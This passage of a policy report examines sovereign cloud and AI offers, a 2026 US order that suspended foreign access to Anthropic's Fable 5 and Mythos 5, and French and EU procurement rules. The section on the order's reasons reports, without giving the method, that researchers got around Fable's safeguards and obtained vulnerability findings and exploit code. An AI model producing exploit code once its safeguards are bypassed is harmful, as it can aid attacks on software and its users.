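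The institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four researchers consults for Google. The researchers state that they worked independently. They mainly found that these offers rearrange dependence on American companies more often than they end it, which is unlikely to please the sponsors. Their advice that governments accept some dependence suits the sponsors better.

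### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

A foreign customer of an American cloud company has to worry that an American court could order the company to hand over the customer's data, as the CLOUD Act allows, and that the US government or the company itself could cut off the service. Some arrangements that help protect the data do nothing to prevent a cut-off.

Meinhardt and colleagues sort the offers by who runs them. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first and second kinds, so it has its own row below.

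| Arrangement | Who holds the encryption keys | Who employs the staff | Whose law applies | What could still be switched off from America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler runs it with added controls (Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud) | The customer, if it chooses to | Microsoft | Local and American | The whole service |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's European companies, unless the customer encrypts its own data | AWS's European companies | European, and probably American through the parent | The whole service, if those companies obeyed their parent |
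| Local partner runs it (S3NS, Bleu) | The partner or the customer | The partner | French and EU | Updates, new features and technical support |
| Disconnected | The customer | The customer or a cleared local contractor | Local | Updates and spare parts |

The last column is an inference from how each arrangement works, since nobody has yet ordered a shutdown of a sovereign cloud.

In the first kind of offer, the American company owns and runs everything, and software limits what it can see. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, after which Microsoft cannot read their files. AI needs readable text, so providers offer a partial remedy called confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside a sealed part of the processor. The customer then has to trust the processor's maker instead of the cloud company.

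None of this keeps the service running. Microsoft and AWS have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. The promise to fight suspension orders implies that the companies are still subject to American orders. A court challenge can take months, during which the customer may be without the service.

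The second kind puts a local company in charge. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence company Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Bleu, a joint venture of the telecoms company Orange and the IT services firm Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. Both sought France's SecNumCloud certificate. The French operator decides who may log in as an administrator, so Google should not have an S3NS customer's files to hand over if an American court ordered it to produce them.

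Google and Microsoft still write the software that S3NS and Bleu run. If an export order stopped them from sending updates, S3NS and Bleu could presumably keep running what they had, but without security fixes the software would become dangerous to use, perhaps within months. A hospital would still have time to move, which is far better than losing its systems overnight.

AWS kept ownership of its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries. The cloud is physically and logically separate from the rest of AWS. Only staff who live in the EU operate it, and AWS plans to require EU citizenship as well. These employees could probably keep the machines running without help from headquarters in Seattle, but it is unclear whether managers of a German subsidiary would refuse an instruction from the company that owns it. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that AWS's cloud offers narrower legal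 protection than the partner-run clouds.

Disconnected clouds, such as Google Distributed Cloud and Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud, run inside the customer's own building or another secure site. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main buyers. AWS built such a system for British intelligence, and the Malaysian company DNeX operates one that uses Google's technology. Disconnected clouds offer the most protection against a cut-off, though some researchers doubt that every system sold as air-gapped really is. One think tank has warned that many European defence agencies remain exposed to a cut-off because their other systems depend heavily on American clouds.

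The demand for local control gave the French companies Thales, Orange and Capgemini a place in a business that Google and Microsoft would otherwise have had to themselves. Customers bear the cost, because all of these arrangements are more expensive and complicated to run than an ordinary cloud. The rules have done less for French model developers, since a ministry can meet its legal requirements by renting space from Bleu without buying a French model.

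A sovereign cloud does not automatically include a frontier model. The developer of a closed model has to agree to its installation there, as happened when Microsoft installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies. Otherwise the customer must use an open-weight model or one from a company such as Mistral, whose models Microsoft now offers for use in customers' own buildings.

### OpenAI for Countries

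OpenAI started its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025 as the foreign counterpart of Stargate, its project to build data centres in the United States. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues could find 18 initiatives under the programme. About half involved a Stargate data centre, and six were only about education. The Australian initiative involved investment in computing outside Stargate.

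A government that joins usually gets a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and may get a data centre in its own country. OpenAI has accepted contributions other than money from partners that lack the capital. Iceland contributed language data in a partnership to preserve Icelandic.

OpenAI's sovereign AI programme gives partner countries access to an OpenAI model that they can adapt to local needs, but they can't inspect its weights or retrain it independently. OpenAI argues that most countries could never build a competitive model and would do better with good access to somebody else's. It runs the programme in coordination with the US government, so a country that relied on the programme for all its advanced AI would need both OpenAI and the US government to remain friendly.

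OpenAI also presents the programme as a democratic alternative to Chinese AI. Its first major Stargate partner abroad was the United Arab Emirates, which the advocacy group Freedom House rates "not free". OpenAI argued that working with such governments can make them more liberal.

Partner governments have little control over OpenAI's plans, as Britain found in April 2026 when the company shelved Stargate UK, a data centre project meant to provide AI computing inside the country. According to Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, OpenAI cited uncertain regulation and high energy prices. It acted without any order from Washington. It was also pulling back from projects in Norway and the United States, perhaps to show financial discipline before its stock market listing. British users kept their existing services, but the government lost capacity it had been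 counting on.

### Nvidia's AI factories

Nvidia's offer to governments is closer to ownership. Its AI factory is a data centre design that comes with chips, networking and software already fitted together, and in some cases it can be running in 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found AI factories led or supported by Nvidia in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. The local partner is often a telephone company, such as Telconet in Ecuador or Ooredoo in Qatar, that already has buildings, power and a state licence. Nvidia also supplies its open-weight Nemotron models and tools for training them on local data.

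Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion a year for Nvidia, or 14% of its revenue. That is roughly thirty times the annual revenue Mistral hopes to reach by the end of 2026. Nvidia also has a defensive motive for these sales, because its biggest customers, the hyperscalers, are designing chips to replace its own. Sovereign AI customers, such as a telephone company in Quito, are unlikely to do the same.

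In a cut-off, these buyers, like Mistral, would keep the chips they have but might not get more. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American export controls. The buyers would also have to rewrite a lot of code to move to chips from AMD or Intel.

Nvidia benefits from government spending on sovereign AI almost regardless of which national champion wins, because Mistral, Cohere and the Korean contest teams all use its chips. Governments that spend to depend less on American AI models usually end up depending more on an American chipmaker, at least for a few years.

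### What the Commerce Department ordered

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a government letter. The letter required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

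The order was aimed only at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Its older models stayed available throughout.

Just Security, a law and policy publication, noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter formally imposed only a licence requirement, but it had the same effect as a ban because Anthropic had no licence that Friday evening.

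The department's legal grounds were odd. It applied a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, to foreigners of every nationality. It also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

It is also doubtful that a model's answer to a foreign user counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the department has held in the past that potential access to a technology is not a release, and Fable users never see the model's weights or code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

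The department could answer that foreign laboratories ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the replies, a practice called distillation, so access gradually gives away the technology. The law review essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as releasing its source code, even though a determined engineer can work back to the source. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and the department lifted it a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

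Sending a foreign customer a copy of a model's weights is much more clearly an export than letting the customer query the model. A ministry that wants to run a closed American model on its own disconnected machines is therefore easier to refuse, but it is much harder to cut off once it has the copy.

### The reasons, and the way back

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit.

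Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. If the result is right, the order briefly kept foreigners from using an American model for something they could already do with a Chinese one. The government did have a reason to act fast. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and that only safeguards separated Fable from Mythos. An official who had just learned that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not know over a weekend how far the bypass went.

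Politics may also have played a part. President Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and the two sides were already in court over the Pentagon's ban. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company resisted. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That suggests a wider worry about hacking, though Anthropic received an order rather than just a request. For a foreign buyer, the OpenAI request is more troubling than the order to Anthropic, because it means that choosing an American supplier on better terms with the White House would not remove the risk.

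According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general sale as soon as possible. On June 26 the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that Benno Kass, a department spokesman, said the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

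The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back for users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had built a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models before release, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

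Foreign and American customers alike got back a slightly worse product, because the new filter also diverts a larger number of harmless programming requests to an older model. Foreign organisations that used Mythos for defence were still waiting for permission after their American counterparts had regained access. The US government now also sees Anthropic's most powerful models before any foreign customer does.

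Sovereign cloud features would not have kept Fable available during those 19 days, because the suspension also covered the access Anthropic sold through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A German bank that stored its data in Frankfurt and held its own encryption keys would have lost the model at the same time as everyone else.

Fable had been on sale for three days when the cut-off came. Hundreds of millions of people could use it, but nobody had yet had time to rebuild a business around it, and the models that companies did depend on kept working. The episode therefore showed that the US government was willing to cut off foreigners without notice, but it showed little about how much damage a cut-off would do to a customer that had used the same model for two years.

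### Whether customers left

The order alarmed Europeans. Three days later, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal and proposed ways for Europe to become more independent. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously until then. Arno Schäfer, head of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, said that customers' conversations had changed, though Schäfer has a commercial interest in that change because UpCloud sells an alternative to American suppliers.

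Despite the alarm, no large foreign company appears to have announced that it dropped Claude because of the suspension. The newspaper article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's limits, and then recovered. Revenue still more than doubled in the quarter that included the cut-off. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter. Foreign caution may have contributed to that slowdown, but so may cheaper models from competitors and the difficulty of doubling revenue every three months.

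American businesses also lost access to Fable, but they kept buying from Anthropic. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by the payments company Ramp, estimates from Ramp customers' spending that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points in a month. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, a cheaper model that soon overtook Fable in business spending. Price seems to have influenced more customers that summer than fear of another suspension.

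These numbers are weak evidence about Europe or Asia. Anthropic's revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in the year before the cut-off, so it could have lost quite a few customers there without its totals falling. Companies on annual contracts may not have been able to leave yet, and a company that added a second supplier as a precaution would still count as a customer of the first. The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's quarterly sales outside the United States and the renewal rates of its foreign customers.

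Companies' stated priorities also suggest caution more than departure. Birchall cites a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, in which 46% of British organisations said that political instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, while 43% said that cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. CUDO Compute sells local computing, so if anything it had a reason to find more worry. It probably collected the answers before June, but Warner thought most executives he spoke to after the cut-off still cared more about cost and performance than sovereignty.

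After the cut-off, governments and investors put money into alternatives, including through Mistral's September funding round and Canada's stake in Cohere. The cut-off helped both companies make their case, but Canada had been funding Cohere since 2024 and Mistral was already growing fast. Meanwhile, the EU was asking for earlier access to American cybersecurity models, so at least one public authority wanted more of the American product.

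Fortune suggested in June that foreign customers might drift towards suppliers in their own countries, but said that Europe had "no real answer" to the American models. The lack of a comparable European model probably explains most of the gap between what buyers said and what they did, because leaving would have meant using a weaker model every day to avoid occasionally losing access to a stronger one.

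Anthropic's prospectus lists the June order among the government actions that could happen again and damage its standing with customers and partners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Lawyers include nearly every possible risk in a prospectus, so the listing is weak evidence of lost business, but it does confirm that the company cannot promise foreign buyers continued access.

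### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Critics accuse the American companies of sovereignty washing, which means labelling a service sovereign when it leaves the customer as dependent as before. Bull, a French computer maker, argues that the practice became much harder to sell after June. Bull has a commercial interest in saying so, but the criticism doesn't depend on it, because a customer of the first kind of cloud can stop Microsoft from reading its files but not from cutting off access to them. An advertisement that calls this sovereignty without saying which problem it solves gives the customer reason to feel misled.

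The critics also point out that these offers can deepen dependence. A country that buys its chips, software and models from Nvidia as one package will find it harder to switch suppliers than a country that bought them separately. The most capable alternatives are also American and subject to the same export law.

Defenders reply that nobody can buy the full independence that critics use as their standard. Warner calls complete technological independence far too expensive and describes sovereignty as a continuum, with countries trying to control the parts that matter most. Meinhardt and colleagues reach a similar view. The smaller companies they surveyed also depend on foreign suppliers for Nvidia's chips, Taiwanese manufacturing, Microsoft's cloud or a model that someone else trained. Nearly every sovereign AI product in the world would count as a sham if relying on American parts were enough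 to make it so.

The better reply concerns what partial control gets the buyer. Take the invented figure used earlier for Mistral, where a stronger American model was worth €200 a year more to a company for each worker. Losing that advantage for 19 days would cost

€200 × 19 / 365 ≈ €10

per worker. Giving it up for good to be safe from such interruptions would cost €200 every year. On those numbers a company would have to expect about 20 suspensions as long as June's in a year before the weaker model became the better choice. The true cost of June was probably below €10, because customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models.

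This reasoning works for a company that writes reports and software, but it fails where even a short interruption can do serious damage. If a power company lost its grid-balancing system for an hour, the harm could outweigh any gain from better office work. A foreign army can't base its plans on a supplier whose government might object to the war. These users need control over the particular system they can't do without, and it is reasonable for them to accept a slower model to get it.

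The defenders also assume that customers can get partial control and frontier capability together, which is becoming less true. Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attempts to get round the safeguards. A bank that won't let its supplier keep any data could not use the model. As models become more dangerous if misused, developers will want to monitor their use more closely, and governments will want a say in who gets them. The newest models may then be the least suited to a sovereign cloud.

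Buyers could settle much of this dispute by specifying how long a service must keep working after its American supplier stops cooperating. Microsoft could not promise any time for its ordinary sovereign cloud. S3NS and Bleu could perhaps promise some months, and a disconnected system running a model whose weights the customer holds could keep working for years. A hospital might ask for six months to move to another service, while a town hall might need no guarantee for its chatbot.

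## European rules on who may sell cloud and AI services to the state

France already requires a cloud company to be able to keep its service running without its foreign suppliers before it can hold France's most sensitive data, although the rules don't say for how many months. This condition is part of SecNumCloud, a security certificate that was voluntary for years and became compulsory for some state work in 2026. The European Commission has since used a sovereignty test in one of its own tenders and has proposed a law that would bring something similar to every member state.

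### What SecNumCloud requires

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, certifies individual cloud services, not whole companies. Much of its rulebook, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), covers ordinary security, such as access, encryption, audits and backups. The last chapter deals with foreign control.

The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. A shareholder based outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold at most 39%. They may not have a veto or a right to appoint most of the board. The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU and run the service from there.

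A certified provider may still use foreign suppliers if they have no technical means of obtaining the data. It must also be able to keep the service running with its own staff or with help available from at least two other companies. These rules allowed S3NS, which depends on Google's updates, to win the certificate. In *SecNumCloud*, Scaleway, a French competitor, objects that ANSSI doesn't regulate the provider's choice of software, so S3NS could still lose those updates.

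The ownership limits would be awkward for Mistral if it wanted a certificate for its own data centres, because it would have to keep the combined stake of its American and Asian investors under 39% and refuse them vetoes. Mistral can avoid these limits by installing its models in another company's certified cloud, because ANSSI's ownership test applies to the cloud provider.

The buyer also gets some protection against lock-in. A provider must let customers leave without penalty if it loses the certificate, and must return their data in documented formats. The certificate does not cover classified defence information, so the French army's secret systems fall under other rules.

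### From recommendation to law

The government first told ministries, in two circulars, to prefer protected clouds. A law of May 2024 then made protection compulsory for particularly sensitive state data, such as data whose exposure could endanger public order, health or life. The law needed a decree to take full effect, and the decree took almost two years.

The decree came into force on April 17, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*, it binds state administrations, their operators and six public interest groups, including the digital health agency. An equivalent certificate from another country in the EU or the European Economic Area also counts. In August an order from the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, made the current version of SecNumCloud the required standard, according to *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud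 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026). Deputies have proposed a bill to extend the obligation, according to the Assemblée nationale.

The decree makes an exception for projects already under way with a provider that doesn't comply. Until a suitable French offer exists, officials can renew the exemption a year at a time. Once one exists, the project has up to 18 months to move. A new SecNumCloud certificate for one provider can therefore start the 18-month period for a project that uses another. OVHcloud, a large French provider, received a certificate for its public cloud ten days after the August order took effect, according to *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud* (Boero, 2026). If officials judged that service good enough to replace an American one, a project using the American one would have until about March 2028 to move.

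The biggest test is the national health data platform, which must move from Microsoft to a certified host by the end of 2026, according to Mondaq.

### Getting the certificate

A candidate for SecNumCloud qualification prepares a file and undergoes an outside evaluation that includes site visits and penetration tests. ANSSI then decides whether to grant the qualification. It is valid for three years, with an audit every year, according to *What is the SecNumCloud Qualification?* by LSTI, one of the evaluators. Free Pro, the business arm of the French telecoms group Iliad, qualified on December 1, 2026 after more than two years of effort, according to Boero's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (2026).

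The French government (2022) called the process demanding and costly, especially for small software companies, and set aside €3.5 million to help them. Split evenly among 20 firms, that would be €175,000 each, which might pay for the first audits but hardly for rebuilding a service. As with FedRAMP in the United States, the expense is the greatest burden for firms with the fewest customers to spread it over.

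More companies are nonetheless gaining SecNumCloud certification. OVHcloud has three certified services. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* also lists Outscale, and S3NS has qualified. Numspot, the hosting company Ecritel and Free Pro joined between September and December 2026. Because the rule became compulsory just as more companies met it, French ministries can now hold a real competition for hosting, though they have much less choice of French AI models to run on it.

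### Numspot and Mistral

Numspot's founders are Banque des Territoires (part of the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts), Bouygues Telecom, the software maker Dassault Systèmes and Docaposte, a subsidiary of the French post office. Its basic service, renting out computing and storage, received the certificate on September 1 (Numspot, 2026). LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026) reports that the company plans a certified AI platform for public bodies and regulated companies, built on Mistral's models and tools. Numspot would run the whole platform, so a hospital or an insurer would not need its own engineers to maintain the model.

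The arrangement gives Mistral a host with a certificate that Mistral lacks, and it gives Numspot something to sell besides storage. But the certificate for the rented machines does not cover the software services that run on them. By late May, Numspot's database and application-hosting services, among others, had passed only the first two steps of certification, and the company hoped to finish by the end of the year.

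The first big customer is Caisse des Dépôts. In May, 19 of its subsidiaries joined a purchasing group that chose Mistral. Numspot is installing Mistral's full range for the group, including the models whose weights Mistral does not publish. Olivier Sichel, who runs Caisse des Dépôts, said that supporting French technology companies was an essential mission and had to be done through orders, above all public ones (Caisse des Dépôts, 2026).

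Caisse des Dépôts showed a preference by ordering from Numspot, though no rule about models required it. Because the group helped to found Numspot, the order is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would choose. Caisse des Dépôts also had a practical reason. Its representative told deputies that Europe had no trusted supplier of the software platforms on which customers build applications, a gap that Numspot exists partly to fill.

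### How the Commission scores sovereignty

France's certificate is only pass or fail, but the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) also ranks the bidders that pass. The Commission published it in October 2025 with a tender to supply cloud services to the EU's own institutions.

The Framework has eight objectives, and the Commission gives a bid a level from 0 to 4 on each. At level 0, foreigners control the service and foreign law governs it. At level 2, EU law applies and is enforceable, but the service still depends substantially on foreign technology. At level 4, the service has no critical foreign dependence. The bid's overall level is its lowest on any objective. The tender required level 2 on every objective.

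Bids that clear the minimum then get a score out of 100:

score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ points available) × weight

Two hypothetical bidders are both at level 2 or above. One is a European host that uses mostly open-source software, and the other is a European company that operates American software.

| Objective | Weight | Host with open-source software | Operator of American software |
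|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (ownership, financing) | 15 | 90% → 13.5 | 60% → 9 |
| Legal (exposure to foreign law) | 10 | 90% → 9 | 80% → 8 |
| Data and AI | 10 | 80% → 8 | 80% → 8 |
| Operations | 15 | 80% → 12 | 60% → 9 |
| Supply chain | 20 | 50% → 10 | 30% → 6 |
| Technology (openness, standards) | 15 | 70% → 10.5 | 40% → 6 |
| Security and compliance | 10 | 80% → 8 | 90% → 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 60% → 3 | 80% → 4 |
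| Total | 100 | 74 | 59 |

The sovereignty score is only part of the quality mark, and price also counts. Suppose sovereignty is worth 18 of the final 100 points and price is worth 40, with the cheapest bid getting all 40 and the others a proportionate share. The first bidder's 15-point lead then becomes 2.7 points, which the second can cancel by charging about 7% less. That is a mild preference among bidders that qualify, and the minimum level matters far more. An American hyperscaler selling directly might score 50, but if its ownership put it at level 1 on the strategic objective, the Commission would reject its bid whatever the price.

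The Commission gives supply chain the largest weight in the table. Exposure to foreign law has one of the smaller weights because the tender already had separate legal safeguards.

For AI, the step from level 2 to level 3 would matter most. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, which followed the tender, requires control of the data, its location and its encryption at level 2, which a host can provide with any open-weight model. At level 3, the AI must be designed in the EU. A buyer that set level 3 as its minimum would exclude Llama, Qwen and Cohere's models, leaving Mistral as the obvious supplier.

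No one can meet Level 4. The Commission concedes in the same document that Europe's dependence on foreign chips and hardware makes Level 4 irrelevant for now, and suggests relaxing it. It also found that checking bidders' declarations about themselves took a great deal of work, which a small town's purchasing office could not easily do.

*Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal* (Fermigier, 2025) finds the framework strikingly close to a "Buy European" proposal that the EuroStack industry group had published only weeks earlier. Both probably drew on the same older French and German schemes, but the resemblance means that companies hoping to win tenders under the framework wanted much the same criteria as the Commission adopted.

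### Who won the €180 million

On April 17, 2026, the European Commission announced four winners of a cloud tender worth up to €180 million over six years. Its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) lists Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French companies OVHcloud and Clever Cloud; the Schwarz Group's STACKIT; Iliad's Scaleway; and a group led by the Belgian operator Proximus. The Proximus group uses services from S3NS, Clarence and Mistral. The Commission said it chose four providers to avoid depending on one.

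The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) took the Proximus win as a sign that foreign technology can count as sovereign if a European company governs it strictly enough. That conclusion follows from the choice of level 2, which the Commission describes as tolerating the loss of updates if a foreign supplier withdraws.

Divided evenly, the award comes to a modest €7.5 million a year for each group, and Mistral shares its part with at least three partners. The award is worth more as a reference for selling to national governments, whose purchases the proposed law would affect.

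### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the act on June 3, 2026. The part that affects competition concerns public buying. The act also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026).

Member states would have to assess the sovereignty risks of the cloud services that support their critical public work, and buy accordingly. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the four levels of assurance. The first requires infrastructure in the EU, which an American hyperscaler could provide with a local data centre. The second requires providers to show that they are independent of other countries, and the third adds European ownership, control and staff. The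 fourth, which includes defence, requires control of the whole supply chain.

Hyperscalers would therefore lose work mainly from the second level up, and how much would depend on which services governments place there. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) expect them to lose little. Buyers could demand higher assurance only for services that contribute to "the preservation of public order", which leaves out much ordinary government work. Irion and Warso conclude that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up a European alternative. They want public buying to favour open-source systems, so they judge the act by a more ambitious goal than the Commission's.

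Another part of the act may reach further. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Regulation establishing a framework of measures* classes it as a preference margin, which gives favoured bidders an advantage when the buyer compares offers. China's 20% deduction for domestic goods is an example of such a margin.

In the second half of November, the act was still before the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, and both must agree to it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the act, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory and worry about losing market access. American providers began criticising it on the day it appeared. Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, complains that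 the act never defines "sovereignty", its central term, an objection both sides might share.

An earlier dispute gives some idea of how governments might divide. When the EU began drafting a common cloud security certificate, France wanted it to include ownership rules like SecNumCloud's. Seven governments, including those of the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and Poland, objected in 2022, and a 2024 draft dropped the rules. Four or more countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law like this one. The seven have about 20%, and adding Germany would bring them to about 38%.

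Germany probably has the deciding vote if countries take the same sides as before, which is doubtful because Dutch politicians have become much more worried about American clouds since 2025. Germany also has more to gain than it did, since STACKIT is one of the Commission's four winners and Berlin is taking a special share in Cohere, which will run on STACKIT.

### Revising the general purchasing rules

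The act covers cloud and AI, but most public buying in the EU follows 2014 directives that require equal treatment of bidders from all member states. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2024 to revise them and allow a preference for European products in strategic sectors. The Commission planned its proposal for 2026. Parliament and the Council must agree on any new text, and if it is a directive, member states will need time to write it into national law. A general preference is therefore unlikely to bind public buyers such as town halls before 2028.

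This revision is the natural place for the preference Mistral wants. Meanwhile, the EU is adding preferences one industry at a time. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, puts the act beside the Net Zero Industry Act and the Industrial Accelerator Act, and warns that EU purchasing rules are becoming a "complex patchwork". A large company can hire lawyers to deal with these rules, but a start-up with 20 staff may give up on public customers.

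### The security exception in world trade law

The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and others belong to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement. For the contracts it covers, each member promises to treat other members' suppliers no worse than its own, and not to treat a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. An ownership cap like France's breaks the second promise unless an exception applies. China is not a member, so European governments can exclude Chinese companies without needing an exception.

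The agreement has two exceptions. The first lets a government take any action "that it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the purchase concerns arms or is indispensable for national security or defence. The second allows measures necessary to protect, among other things, public order, safety or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

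Police files and military plans fit the first exception easily, but payroll and meeting notes fit neither. The Commission's "public order" threshold matches the wording of the second exception, probably on purpose. Irion and Warso find this threshold too restrictive, but it also gives the EU a legal defence. If the EU widened the preference to all public AI, as Mistral would like, the preference would be much harder to defend as anything other than industrial policy.

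It is unclear how strictly a judge would read the first exception. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel found that similar wording in the agreement on goods does not leave every judgment to the government that invokes it. But the WTO's appeal body has not functioned since the end of that year, so a government that loses can leave the case undecided by appealing. The US government would be more likely to respond with tariffs than with a lawsuit. Its complaint would also be weak, since it tells its own agencies to favour American AI.

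### Is a preference worth its price?

Mistral argues that a cut-off would do shared harm that no single office counts. As an invented example, suppose a European service costs an office €10,000 a year more than an American one and lowers the office's own expected loss from a cut-off by €4,000. The office is €6,000 better off buying the American service. But buying the European one would also have helped to keep a European supplier in business, with staff and machines that others could turn to in an emergency. If that is worth €8,000 to the other offices together, the country loses €2,000 each time an office makes the best choice for itself. Nobody knows the real size of this benefit to other offices, but the June cut-off made it look larger.

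Public orders might also help European providers recover some scale. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports that their combined market share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, while the EU was spending billions on cloud initiatives. The fall may mean that grants achieve little without customers, or that European providers were losing for reasons public orders won't fix.

Opponents say that buyers would pay more for weaker tools and have fewer bidders. The same article describes a risk that institutions could end up with certified providers that cannot support serious AI work. This worry is well founded for models, because Mistral lags behind and lacks European rivals, but it is weaker for hosting, where the Commission's tender includes four groups and new certificates are issued every few weeks.

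Choosing the strongest supplier can also delay a project. France picked Microsoft for its health data platform on performance grounds, and objections to an American host then slowed the platform for years.

Neither side has good figures for the total cost of preferring European suppliers. The best-known number is from the consultancy Asterès, which estimated in 2025 that European organisations spend €264 billion a year on American cloud services and software. Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy such services, commissioned the study. Its members had been complaining about their suppliers' prices, so they had a reason to want a large number. The estimate also measures current spending, while the cost of a preference depends on how much more the replacements would cost and how much worse they would be.

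The argument about shared risk supports paying something to keep alternative suppliers in business, but not necessarily by excluding bidders. France could pay two or three providers to hold spare capacity and let offices that handle nothing sensitive buy what they like. Taxpayers would see that cost, which may be why governments prefer a rule whose cost is spread across many purchasing budgets.

### The suppliers with most to gain

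European cloud companies stand to gain most, because the main test in all these instruments is who runs the service. OVHcloud belongs to one of the Commission's winning groups and holds three French certificates. Iliad has won twice, through Scaleway in Brussels and Free Pro in France. The Schwarz Group gains through STACKIT.

Google gains too. Through S3NS, it gives up control of the French service but keeps the income from its technology in a market that would otherwise be closing to it. Nvidia loses nothing as long as the Commission treats dependence on foreign chips as unavoidable.

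How much Mistral gains depends on whether governments require a European model, as the Commission's level 3 does, or only a European host.

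## What protected demand does to market concentration

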